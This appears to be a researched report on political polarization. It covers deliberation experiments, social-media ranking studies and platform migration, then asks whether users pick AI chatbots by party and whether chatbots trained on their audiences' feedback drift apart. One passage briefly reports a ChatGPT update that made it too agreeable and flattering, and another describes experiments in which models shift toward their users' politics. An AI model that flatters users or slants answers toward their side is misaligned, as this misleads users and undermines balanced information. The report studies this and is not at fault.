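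The effect on feelings came mainly from Labour supporters. Labour was then in opposition, and Hobolt and her coauthors suggest that supporters of an opposition party may be more susceptible, but this is a guess because the experiment included only two parties.

### Which feature of a discussion matters

Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, have produced very different results from the Colorado experiment. Organizers invite a representative sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and divide them into mixed groups with trained moderators. Participants also question experts, and at the end they each fill in a private questionnaire instead of agreeing on a verdict.

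In 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five major issues. Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on policy and felt less hostile toward each other.

This event differed from the Colorado experiment in several ways, any of which could explain the result. Mixed groups and balanced briefings both make the arguments people hear less one-sided. Moderators and private questionnaires may reduce the pressure to match the rest of the group. Everyone in Fishkin's experiment was in a mixed group, so it can't show how much the mixing contributed.

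The British experiment shows that mixing makes a difference even without strong rules of discussion, which Hobolt and colleagues deliberately avoided. Other experiments suggest that rules can help without mixing. Hobolt and colleagues cite Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015), among others, who found that discussion can make even like-minded groups less extreme when it follows norms of respect and openness. Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019) attributed such results to the structure of the discussion.

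Either feature can therefore limit group polarization over policy. A like-minded town could hold public meetings with a moderator and a fair summary of the opposing case, and might avoid becoming more extreme. Everyday conversations are harder to fix this way because they rarely have a moderator or a briefing, so who takes part probably matters more. The evidence that rules work without mixing is mostly about opinions on policy, so a well-run meeting of allies may do little to improve their feelings toward political opponents.

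### Conversations between political opponents

If separation makes people more hostile, an occasional conversation with the other side might be an easy remedy. Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, tested this by having Americans talk on a video call with a stranger who supported either the other party or their own.

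Conversations across party lines reduced affective polarization when people discussed their idea of a perfect day, but had no detectable effect when they discussed the strengths of their own party and the flaws of the other. The reduction usually did not last, and the conversations did not change attitudes toward democratic accountability, such as support for democratic norms.

This seems to conflict with the British finding that mixed groups left people less hostile even though they discussed a divisive policy. One possible reason is that two people can argue about asylum rules without attacking each other, whereas listing the other party's flaws is close to criticizing the person on the screen. The British participants also talked in groups, so nobody had to defend a party alone.

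In-person conversations around Philadelphia gave a more hopeful result. Researchers held them throughout 2019 with more than 500 Democrats and Republicans, and report in The Fulcrum's *Reducing hostility with cross-party conversations* that partisan hostility fell by almost 20 percent. But participants first read a short article, and Hobolt and colleagues point out that the mixed groups read about agreement between the parties while the single-party groups read about polarization. Some of the difference may therefore come from the article rather than the conversation.

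The benefit may sometimes last longer than Santoro and Broockman found. CIVICA's *Bridging the divide* describes an experiment in which talking to a supporter of another party reduced affective polarization, and the effect was still visible three months later. Participants had expected these conversations to be unpleasant, but enjoyed them as much as conversations with their own side. They had also expected to learn slightly less from them, and they did, partly because they were skeptical of what the other person told them.

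Fang, Heuser and Stötzer (2025) studied a nationwide German program that paired strangers for private meetings about divisive political questions. People who met someone like-minded developed more extreme opinions. Those who met an opponent did not move toward that person's opinions, but they viewed the other side more favorably. Volunteers for the program were probably more open to disagreement than most people.

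These experiments suggest that conversation is better at reducing dislike than at producing agreement. That still helps towns that have to share a river, since people can bargain with opponents they don't despise. But arranged conversations are a poor replacement for the accidental disagreement Mutz describes, because they reach few people and may need repeating.

### Why minorities may need separate spaces

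In a mixed community, people in the minority face more disagreement than people in the majority. If 90 residents of a town support a rule and 10 oppose it, each opponent disagrees with about 91 percent of the other residents, while each supporter disagrees with only about 10 percent. If people often keep quiet to avoid conflict, as Mutz found, the opponents have far more occasions to do so, and the supporters may never learn what the opponents think.

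The philosopher Nancy Fraser argued in a 1990 essay that subordinated groups need places to talk among themselves. Her main example was American feminism, in which women used bookstores, journals and meetings to develop terms such as "sexual harassment" for experiences that public debate had ignored. Mutz similarly observes that like-minded people can help one another recognize common problems and act on them together. A group that becomes more extreme through such talk isn't necessarily mistaken, since its members may have been too timid before.

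Separate groups can also turn their members against everyone else. Mutz cites Berman's study of Weimar Germany, which had many clubs and associations, but people mostly joined those of their own social group. The clubs made people politically active but also deepened the divisions between groups, and Hitler found much of his support among club members.

Feminist groups differed from these associations partly because they took the ideas they had worked out in private to courts, workplaces and legislatures, where others could answer them. Most of their members also lived and worked among people who disagreed with them. Fraser's argument therefore supports meeting separately within a shared community more clearly than it supports moving to a separate one, unless the larger community refuses to listen.

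## What chosen news and social media did to shared facts

Changing a news source is much easier than changing towns or friends, since people can switch channels or unfollow an account in a second. News and social media therefore let millions of people choose their own sources before chatbots did.

### The echo-chamber prediction

In *Republic.com* (2001), Sunstein imagined everyone reading a "Daily Me", a newspaper containing only what the reader had chosen in advance. He feared that people would come across fewer opinions they hadn't sought, share fewer experiences with other citizens, and grow more extreme by listening to their own side. This became known as the echo-chamber hypothesis. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Eli Pariser also worried that website algorithms that learn from a reader's clicks might hide opposing views without the reader asking them to.

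A one-sided feed counts against exit-based pluralism if it results from the user's own choices, but less clearly so if a company's ranking program produced it.

### Users' choices and Facebook's ranking

During the 2020 American election, González-Bailón and colleagues compared the political news that 208 million Facebook users could have seen, the news that appeared in their feeds, and the news they engaged with, for example by clicking on it. According to *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023), a summary from IDDP, an institute at George Washington University, liberals and conservatives were more segregated at each successive stage. A substantial part of the news also had an exclusively conservative audience.

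Users' choices matter before Facebook ranks the posts, when people pick their friends and pages, and afterward, when they decide what to click. The dispute is about the ranking itself. A letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), argues that the study's own data do not show that ranking increased segregation overall. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, a longer critique, cites another 2020 study in which ranking showed people less political content from like-minded sources than a chronological feed did.

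An earlier experiment found that Facebook's algorithm did filter news by users' politics. Levy (2020), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, randomly assigned American Facebook users to be invited to follow up to four liberal or four conservative news outlets. Among people who accepted, Facebook showed substantially fewer posts from outlets that opposed their politics than from outlets that matched them. Both results can be true, since Levy studied newly followed news outlets in 2018 and the later comparison covered political content from all sources in 2020. An algorithm that learns from clicks also reflects users' own choices, so nobody can divide responsibility exactly between the algorithm and its users.

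Few Facebook feeds were completely one-sided. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) found that the median American user got 50.4 percent of their feed from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7 percent from those on the other political side. About one user in five got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources. Political content made up about 7 percent of the median user's feed.

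### Changing what people see on Facebook

Nyhan and colleagues then tested whether one-sided feeds make people more polarized. For three months around the 2020 election, Facebook ranked all content from like-minded sources lower in the feeds of about half of 23,377 volunteers. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2 percent of what these people saw, compared with 53.7 percent in the control group. Less than half of the replacement content came from the other side, and the rest came from sources with no clear leaning.

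The change had no measurable effect on any of the eight main outcomes, which included affective polarization, extreme opinions and belief in false claims. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. Meta, Facebook's owner, took part in the research but could not block publication. Related experiments, which removed reshared posts or showed posts in order of time, also left political attitudes unchanged, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

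One reason may be that the experiment changed little of what people heard about politics. The average person in the control group viewed 267 posts a day. If 7 percent of them were political and half of those came from like-minded sources, cutting like-minded content by a third would have removed only about three political posts a day. People also clicked on or reacted to a larger share of the like-minded posts they still saw.

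Levy's experiment changed the news people received and had a small effect. About half the people who received an offer followed at least one new outlet, and they visited the outlets' websites more often, even when the outlets opposed their politics. Over the next two weeks, the news sites the two groups visited differed in slant by 14 percent of the usual difference between liberals and conservatives.

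About two months later, Levy asked participants to rate their feelings toward each party from 0 to 100 degrees. The gap between the ratings was 0.58 degrees smaller among people offered opposing outlets than among those offered like-minded ones. Political opinions did not detectably change. However, *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* describes an experiment in which seeing opposing views on Twitter increased polarization.

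### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

Regular viewers of partisan television see much more one-sided news. In September 2020, Broockman and another political scientist, Joshua Kalla, studied roughly 800 people who said they watched 14 hours of Fox News a week. According to CJR (2022), a journalism magazine, the researchers paid more than 300 of these viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead and quizzed them on the content. The paid group watched nearly six hours of CNN a week. Since 92 percent of the participants were Republicans, they might have dismissed what they heard on CNN.

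People who watched opposing news learned from it and their attitudes became more moderate, as the title of Poliscidata's *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* indicates. Picot reports in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that Broockman and Kalla explain this by "partisan coverage filtering", in which networks choose what to report according to whether it helps their side. Suppose one channel covers every cost overrun on a tram line and another covers every rise in passenger numbers. All the reports may be accurate, but the two audiences will know different facts about the line.

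This is stronger evidence of a loss of shared facts than anything from the Facebook experiments. But it covers only one month and one network's audience, and nobody paid CNN viewers to watch Fox. Participants could also keep watching Fox, which may have weakened the effect.

The experiment needed payments because few regular viewers would have changed channels without them. Research by Broockman and David Rothschild, as described by PolitiFact, found that television echo chambers were more partisan and more persistent than online ones. Gentzkow and Shapiro's low isolation figure for cable news doesn't rule this out, because an average over the whole audience can be low even if a smaller group watches only one side.

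### What short experiments can miss

Removing something in an experiment may not undo the effects it has already had. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to its algorithmic feed or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. This let them compare the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

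Switching the algorithm on moved people's views in a conservative direction. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching it off had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after it was switched off. Neither change altered affective polarization.

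If other platforms work the same way, the Facebook experiments may have come too late, because their participants had already built their networks. Two facts weaken this explanation. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the results depended on how long people had used Facebook. The X users who started without the algorithm had chosen to turn it off, so they may have reacted differently from other people, even though Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for characteristics such as age and education.

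Comparing two groups also hides any effect that reaches both. Suppose politicians become more insulting because insults spread well on social media. People with altered feeds and people with ordinary ones hear the same insults on television, so comparing the two groups shows no difference, even if the country has changed a lot.

Studies of overall use capture more of these effects. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarized. Most studies in the systematic review also link digital media to greater polarization. Many of them are correlational, though, and people who detest the other party may spend more time online.

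### Connection as a cause of polarization

Törnberg's *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (2022) reverses the echo-chamber hypothesis. In his model, digital media polarize people by connecting them with others far away. "Partisan sorting" here means that opinions, identities and tastes line up with party, whether or not anyone moves.

Suppose most Democrats in one town want a tram and most Republicans oppose it, while in another town the positions are reversed. If people are influenced mainly by their neighbors, neither party has a national position on trams, and a Democrat in one town agrees with Republicans in the other. Once Democrats across the country follow and imitate one another online, one view of trams becomes the Democratic view everywhere. As this happens with other issues, people have fewer reasons to side with anyone from the other party.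 India Education Diary's *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think*, a reprint of a university press release, gives the example of a Mississippi Republican who may have more in common with a Mississippi Democrat than with a Texas Republican.

This would explain why making Facebook feeds less like-minded had so little effect, since people with mixed feeds still take part in the same national conflict. But this is a computer model, so it can show that the process could happen, not how much of actual polarization it caused.

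In the model, local differences keep politics from hardening into two national camps, which is an argument for letting people form separate communities. But local differences have this effect only if members of both parties influence each other within each town, which can't happen where only one party remains.

### Leaving one platform for another

Users who dislike a platform can also leave it. Truth Social, which Trump's media company launched in 2022, offered conservatives an alternative to the large platforms. Bluesky later attracted people leaving X, many of them after the November 2024 election. Researchers know much more about Bluesky because it gives them open access to its data.

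Bluesky had over 35 million users by April 2025, according to *Who Leads in the Shadows?* (2025), a study of congressional Democrats on the platform. But registering is a weak form of exit, because people can keep their old accounts. In *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025), Salloum, Iannucci and colleagues recorded all activity between December 2024 and May 2025 and found that on an average day about 1.9 million users liked a post and about a million wrote one.

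*Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) used about 207,000 Twitter accounts to examine which academics joined Bluesky. Academics are not typical users, but among them the topics most closely associated with joining were Twitter itself, affirmative action and artificial intelligence. If many of the posts about Twitter were complaints, this fits Hirschman's argument that the people most likely to use their voice are often the first to leave.

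Bluesky is politically lopsided. In *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025), about 75 percent of the users who had shared at least five links to rated websites leaned left, including those only slightly left of center. Salloum and colleagues found that on the most polarized topics, the smaller side made up only 1 to 2 percent of users. They consider Bluesky more politically uniform than platforms used to be, but according to the longitudinal analysis, Twitter also leaned liberal before Elon Musk bought it.

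These figures describe Bluesky's users but can't show whether moving there changed anyone's opinions. The departures also can't explain all of X's rightward lean, because its algorithm already favored conservative posts in 2023, before the post-election wave.

### The newest ranking experiments

Recent experiments that targeted hostile posts instead of like-minded sources have had clearer results. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, built a browser extension that used a language model to find posts on X expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. For a week, it moved these posts down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'. Seeing fewer of these posts made people 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party, and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder.

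In a later and much longer test during the 2024 election, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five new rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months. Together, the new rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler toward their own side.

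| Experiment | What changed | Length | Feelings toward the parties | Opinions or knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | Offers to follow opposing instead of like-minded outlets | 2 months | Gap 0.6 degrees smaller | No detectable change in opinions |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less like-minded content | 3 months | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | No measurable change | More conservative on several issues |
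| Piccardi and colleagues | Far fewer hostile posts | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party | – |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings | 6 months | Gap 1.5 degrees smaller | No detectable change in news knowledge |

The evidence now supports a modest version of Sunstein's fear. What people see in their feeds can change how they feel about opponents and what they think about current issues, but the effects are small, and hostility seems to matter more than the number of like-minded sources. Ranking by popularity may also favor the wrong posts. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found in controlled experiments that combining personalized rankings with rewards for engagement made audiences more polarized.

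There is less evidence on shared facts. One of Stray and colleagues' feed rankings added posts from credible news outlets of varied politics, which made up as much as 15 percent of the feed. It reduced affective polarization, but the people who saw it did no better on questions about the news.

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because politicians and other popular users would then have a reason to post differently. Their experiment couldn't test this because it changed what a few thousand people saw without changing everyone else's incentives.

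## Do people choose AI systems by politics, and do the systems then drift apart?

People who moved from X to Bluesky had to leave followers behind. Switching chatbots is easier because users have no followers to lose. Even a weak political preference might therefore determine which chatbot a person uses, and a system that learns from its users might gradually come to reflect their politics.

### How choosing a chatbot differs from choosing a town

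Mummolo and Nall found that housing costs prevent many people from acting on their wish for like-minded neighbors. Price rarely stops people from switching between chatbots, because most have a free version. But switching may become harder over time if a chatbot has stored months of conversations that its competitors don't have.

Many people also use several systems. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* shows that 44 percent of American adults used ChatGPT in February 2026, 24 percent Gemini, 17 percent Copilot, 14 percent Meta AI, 8 percent Grok, 6 percent Claude and 3 percent Character.ai. These shares add up to 116 percent, but only 49 percent of adults used any chatbot, so the average user used about 2.4. Someone who asks Grok and ChatGPT the same question can see where their answers differ.

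Chatbots have no shared tax base that shrinks when well-off users leave. When a user leaves, the company loses at most a subscription fee, along with any feedback the user would have given. Income does affect who uses chatbots at all. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66 percent of upper-income Americans use them, compared with 41 percent of lower-income Americans. But that gap comes from unequal access, not from people sorting themselves among systems.

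Unlike neighbors, a chatbot's users never meet. They can affect one another only if the company trains the chatbot on their feedback.

Towns often try to keep people out, but chatbot companies usually want more users, so restrictions on who can use a chatbot tend to come from employers instead. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that the Democratic National Committee bars its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allows Gemini. An official gave a practical reason rather than a political one, saying that Gemini works well with the committee's existing tools.

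The largest difference between AI systems and the towns in Tiebout's model is that the towns stay fixed, while AI systems can learn from their users. If they do, political sorting can change the answers each system gives as well as who uses it.

### What Democrats and Republicans use

Republicans and Democrats use chatbots at nearly the same rate, 49 and 50 percent respectively in Gottfried and colleagues' survey of 5,119 adults. Democrats use AI at work somewhat more often (30.1 versus 25 percent in early 2026), but *The Politics of AI* finds that this gap is not statistically significant after accounting for education.

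There are fewer figures on which party uses which chatbot. EMI Research Solutions' market-research survey, *From I've Heard of That to I Use It*, found that 56 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT. Its respondents use ChatGPT more than Pew's do, so they may not be typical, but many people in both parties clearly use ChatGPT, the most popular system.

People who work in politics are more divided. The table shows the percentage of political consultants who use each tool, according to the American Association of Political Consultants' *2026 Member Survey*.

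| Tool | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 77 | 67 |
| Gemini | 48 | 56 |
| Claude | 45 | 34 |
| Copilot | 16 | 33 |
| Grok | 5 | 25 |

*The partisan divide in campaign AI use* describes another survey, of only 68 campaign professionals, in which Claude's users also leaned Democratic and almost all Grok users were Republicans. But ChatGPT's users leaned Republican in this survey and Democratic in the survey of consultants, so the pattern for Claude and Grok is more believable than any for ChatGPT. Neither survey is strong evidence about ordinary users, who care less about politics than people who make a living from it.

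Most people don't choose a chatbot for its politics, because they seldom ask it about politics. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 13 percent of adults got news from chatbots. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that only 8 percent used one for information about the elections. Someone who uses a chatbot for emails and recipes may never find out how it answers questions about abortion.

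### An experiment on choosing by politics

Usage figures can't show whether people use an AI system because of politics, price, habit or an employer's decision. Michael Heseltine and co-authors (2026) tried to separate these causes in an experiment with 1,884 Americans, which Törnberg and colleagues describe. Participants judged answers from four AI systems and later chose one to use, with payment for accurate answers. A random half saw the systems' brand names, and the rest saw neutral labels. Heseltine and his co-authors also randomized whether people saw political or general-knowledge material first.

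Democrats' and Republicans' choices differed by 10.3 percentage points in the initial task and by 19.9 points in the paid one. Republicans were more likely to choose Grok and Democrats to choose Claude. Money may not have caused the increase, because people made the paid choice later, after they had seen the systems' answers. But the gap remained even when people could lose money. One explanation is that people expect a system that shares their politics to be more accurate, so paying them for accuracy gives them no reason to choose a different one.

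A 20-point gap produces only modest segregation. Suppose equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans choose between two systems, with 60 percent of Democrats choosing one and 60 percent of Republicans choosing the other. The isolation index would be 0.04, close to Gentzkow and Shapiro's 0.033 for cable television and about half their 0.075 for online news. It would be lower if some people used both systems.

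Overall, 71 percent of people also returned to a system they had preferred before, compared with the 25 percent expected if they had picked among the four at random. Törnberg and colleagues' calculations imply a rate of about 65 percent when the systems had neutral labels and 77 percent when they had names. Some of this is probably habit or brand attachment, but people also return to a system because it is good.

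### How different the systems are

If every AI system gave the same political answers, choosing among them by party would have little effect on what people read. In some tests, their answers are similar. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a study that gave 26 models the Political Compass, a questionnaire that scores people on economic and social attitudes. All but one scored in the same left-libertarian quadrant. The paper also notes that answers to such questionnaires depend more on how the questions are asked than on the model.

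Other tests find a sharp divide. In October 2026, the research group Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American races, and told them to give one name and not evade the question. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that, among answers naming a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat in 97 percent and Grok chose the Republican in 92 percent.

Few ordinary users would see anything like this, because Convovo used the interface for software developers, and the ChatGPT and Grok apps declined the same question. Even through the developer interface, each model refused more than a fifth of the time. When Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three attempts in 441 of the 479 races. The models can evidently be pushed into opposite partisan choices, but these results don't show how often that happens in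 normal use.

A few chatbots are political by design, such as Arya, which belongs to Gab, a social network popular with the far right. *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026) reports an analysis which found that Arya, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude and DeepSeek handled political questions very differently. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested five mainstream chatbots and two openly political ones, and describes the performance of chatbots from conservative social media sites as uneven. People who choose such a system for its politics may therefore get worse answers on other subjects. Pew's table of chatbot brands doesn't list Arya, so the share of the public that uses it is unknown.

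A company could avoid that problem by offering several versions of one good model. Political scientist Andrew Hall, quoted by Stanford Graduate School of Business, says this would make people feel less coerced, but asks whether it is good for someone's chosen AI to tell them only what they already believe. Manhattan Institute's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* also warns that politically varied systems could worsen polarization.

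### Whether people want a system that takes their side

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Hall asked 10,007 Americans to compare pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, without saying which model wrote them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* summarizes the 180,126 ratings. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favored Democratic views. A simple instruction to be neutral made the answers seem less slanted and increased users' satisfaction.

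The results are too weak to establish the conclusion Hall draws from them in *AI's Political Architecture*, that neither party's supporters want an AI that keeps them in an echo chamber. An early abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), reports that neutral answers increased interest in using the models only modestly, and only among Republicans. Since the usual answers leaned toward the Democrats, the neutral ones were also closer to Republicans' own views, so Republicans may have preferred them because they wanted agreement rather than neutrality.

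Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, separated these two wishes by also showing people answers that took their side. Their dataset, PARETO, covers 20 issues such as abortion and gun control. For each issue they took ten questions from Reddit, ranging from strongly in favor to strongly against, and collected eight answers to each question. Five were the ordinary answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. GPT also wrote the other three, one arguing for each side and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each. The 7,434 participants stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing where it came from.

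They define the most neutral answer as the one that pleases both sides as much and as equally as possible. Suppose supporters and opponents of a policy give one answer approval scores of 0.80 and 0.40, a second 0.65 and 0.62, and a third 0.50 and 0.50. The third is perfectly even, but both sides rate the second higher, so the third is ruled out. Of the remaining two, the second has the smaller gap and counts as the most neutral.

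Balanced answers met this standard most often. The two sides' approval of them differed by less than 5 percent on average, and people's approval of them was less than 10 percent below their approval of answers that took their own side. Every issue had at least one answer that both sides rated highly. The ordinary answers leaned liberal for every model except Grok, whose lean varied by issue.

The PARETO result is the best evidence that one system could satisfy people who disagree, but it measures approval of a single answer. Participants didn't have to choose between a balanced system and a partisan one. They still slightly preferred answers that agreed with them, and a mild preference can separate people when nothing else distinguishes their options, as it does in Schelling's models. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* cites research in which people preferred personalized chatbots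 that shared their political views, even though the chatbots left them less informed.

### Training identical models on different audiences

Törnberg and colleagues tested whether feedback from different audiences can make identical models disagree. They used Pew survey questions for which they knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered.

1. Take two copies of one model and have it write eight answers to each of 500 questions on which the parties differ widely. Each answer has to pick one of the survey's options.
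2. Create 50 simulated users per question for each copy. One copy's users are 90 percent Democrats and the other's are 90 percent Republicans.
3. Let each simulated user mark the answer most popular with their party as the better one and the least popular as the worse one.
4. Train each copy to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.
5. Ask both copies 160 new questions on which the parties also differ widely, without mentioning the user's politics.

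The copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B then chose different answers to 40.9 percent of the new questions, compared with 20.6 percent for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1 percent for Mistral-7B. Each figure is an average of five complete runs. In every run, the copy that received mostly Democratic feedback gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. All three models are small by current standards. The last part of each name gives the approximate size in billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

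Some of the disagreement may be chance. Two copies trained on the same feedback might also differ a little, and Törnberg and colleagues did not train such a pair for comparison. But chance can't easily explain why the difference went in the expected direction in all 15 runs. The amount of disagreement also depended heavily on the strength of the training. Lighter training produced disagreement on only 3.1 percent of questions for Qwen and 3.8 percent for Mistral.

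Feedback on one subject, such as immigration, may also change a model's answers on another, such as taxes, but not in every model. When Törnberg and colleagues left a whole subject, such as foreign policy, out of the feedback and tested the copies on it, the Qwen copies still disagreed on 34 to 40 percent of questions, depending on the wording of the instructions. Mistral's political shift carried over reliably only to economic policy and welfare, and GPT-OSS's shifts varied in direction.

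An audience split of 90 to 10 is far more extreme than anything in the choice experiment. Two equally sized audiences split this way would have an isolation index of 0.64, higher than the 0.394 that Gentzkow and Shapiro found among people who discuss politics together. Törnberg and colleagues call the 90 to 10 split a stress test, not an estimate of today's market.

They also tried mixing the audiences' feedback, using an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. "Pooled" feedback came from the whole survey population instead of from the copy's own audience.

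| Share of feedback that was pooled | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

Each row is a single run. Rerunning the top row's settings with different random choices gave 26.9 percent, so differences of about five points mean little. The fall from 31.9 to 3.8 percent is much too large to dismiss as random variation.

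The 75 percent row is the most relevant to actual users. If the population is evenly divided, a mix of 75 percent pooled feedback and 25 percent feedback from a 90–10 audience resembles feedback from a 60–40 audience, which is about the split in the choice experiment. With this mix, the copies disagreed on 10 percent of questions, compared with 3.8 percent when both had the same kind of feedback. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the amount of sorting seen so far would have a much smaller effect than the headline figures show.

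### One cycle of choosing and learning

Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users repeatedly choosing among four systems that learn from the people who choose them, a feedback loop that training a model once can't show. Each user i has a fixed political position xᵢ between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and each system m has a position zₘ on the same scale. The systems start close to the center, with small random differences.

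A system's appeal to a user depends on how close their positions are:

Uᵢₘ = −α × |xᵢ − zₘ| + ρ (only if user i chose system m last time)

Here α is how much users care about political fit and ρ is how strongly they tend to return to the same system. The chance of choosing a system rises with its appeal:

Pᵢₘ = e^(Uᵢₘ) / Σ e^(Uᵢₖ)

where Σ adds up the values for all the systems. Each system then moves toward its audience:

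new zₘ = zₘ + η × (fₘ − zₘ) − λ × zₘ

Here fₘ is the average feedback from the system's own users, which reflects their positions plus some noise. η is how fast the system learns from that feedback, and λ is the strength of the pull back toward the center, which a company might apply to keep its model from changing too much. The standard values are α = 4, ρ = 0, η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01.

A simpler case with two systems shows one cycle. Half the users are at −0.4 and half at 0.4, and the systems start at −0.05 and 0.05.

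1. **Users choose.** A left-wing user is 0.35 from the left system and 0.45 from the right one, so the appeals are −1.4 and −1.8. The user picks the left system with a probability of about 60 percent. Right-wing users do the reverse.
2. **Audiences give feedback.** The left system's audience is 60 percent left-wing and 40 percent right-wing, so its average position is about −0.079.
3. **Systems learn.** The audience pulls the left system outward by 0.05 × 0.029, or 0.00145. The pull toward the center takes back 0.0005. The system ends at about −0.051 and the other at 0.051.

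The distance between the two systems has grown by about 2 percent, from 0.1 to 0.1019. In the next cycle they are slightly easier to tell apart, so their audiences become slightly more one-sided. If this continues long enough, the systems settle near −0.26 and 0.26, and almost 90 percent of each audience comes from one side.

Now suppose users care half as much about politics (α = 2), but the systems start twice as far apart, at −0.1 and 0.1. The audiences again split 60 to 40, and the left system's audience again averages −0.079. That audience is now closer to the center than the system is, so its feedback pulls the system inward. The distance between the systems shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.196, and over time the difference fades.

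For small differences in this two-system case, the systems move apart only if:

0.4 × α > 1 + λ/η

With the standard values, the systems move apart only if α, the strength of political sorting, is above 3. Systems that learn faster from their users need less sorting to move apart. They need more if λ, the pull toward the center, is stronger, and raising λ from 0.01 to 0.05 raises the threshold for α to 5. The full simulation behaves the same way, and in borderline cases, users' habit of returning to the same system can lead the systems to separate.

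We can't tell from the choice experiment which side of this line real users are on. The 19.9-point party gap could mean that people care a lot about small differences between systems, with α at about 4, or that they care half as much about differences twice as large, with α at about 2. In the simplified case, the systems drift apart if α is 4 and converge if it is 2. Measuring how different the systems seem to users would therefore help more than measuring the party gap again.

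If the systems begin to separate, small early differences last. Initial and final positions in the simulation had a correlation of 0.974, so a system that started slightly to the left of the others usually stayed there. Törnberg and colleagues also ran a version that let people choose systems as usual but shuffled the feedback at random among users. The drift largely vanished, which confirms that it came from each system learning from its own audience. Giving all the systems everyone's feedback had much the same effect. In the 60–40 example, this would move both systems inward, reducing the distance between them from 0.1 to 0.094 in one cycle.

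### From the simulation to real companies

Several features of the training experiment probably exaggerate the drift. Simulated Democrats always backed the answer most popular with Democrats, even if nearly half of actual Democrats preferred another. Most feedback from real users is about things like clarity or working code, not politics. The tests also used multiple-choice questions, whereas people usually ask chatbots open ones.

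Nobody has shown people the two trained copies and asked which they prefer, so the choice experiment and the training experiment remain separate, and we don't know whether users would notice the difference between the copies. Largely the same researchers ran both experiments, and no other team has yet repeated either.

User feedback can change a deployed system. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable, and *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* reports that the company promised to rely less on short-term feedback. But that update made ChatGPT more flattering to everybody and did not move it toward one party. Companies reveal little about how they use feedback, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a system is drifting politically.

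Grok has changed the most, but its users may not be the reason. Hall reports that Americans rated it the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025, a year before Grok 4.7 picked so many Republicans in Convovo's test. Brookings also found that Grok was the only mainstream chatbot to have shifted noticeably with politics in Washington. The tests differ too much to measure the change exactly. xAI can alter Grok's instructions or training on purpose, and a company that wants a partisan audience can make its product partisan this way without waiting for user feedback.

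Shared sources may keep AI systems from drifting apart. Miyazaki and Hall studied voting advice from five models in Japan and concluded that the advice may depend as much on the information the models retrieve as on how companies trained them. Rival systems that search the same web pages will often work from the same material, whatever their users think of it.

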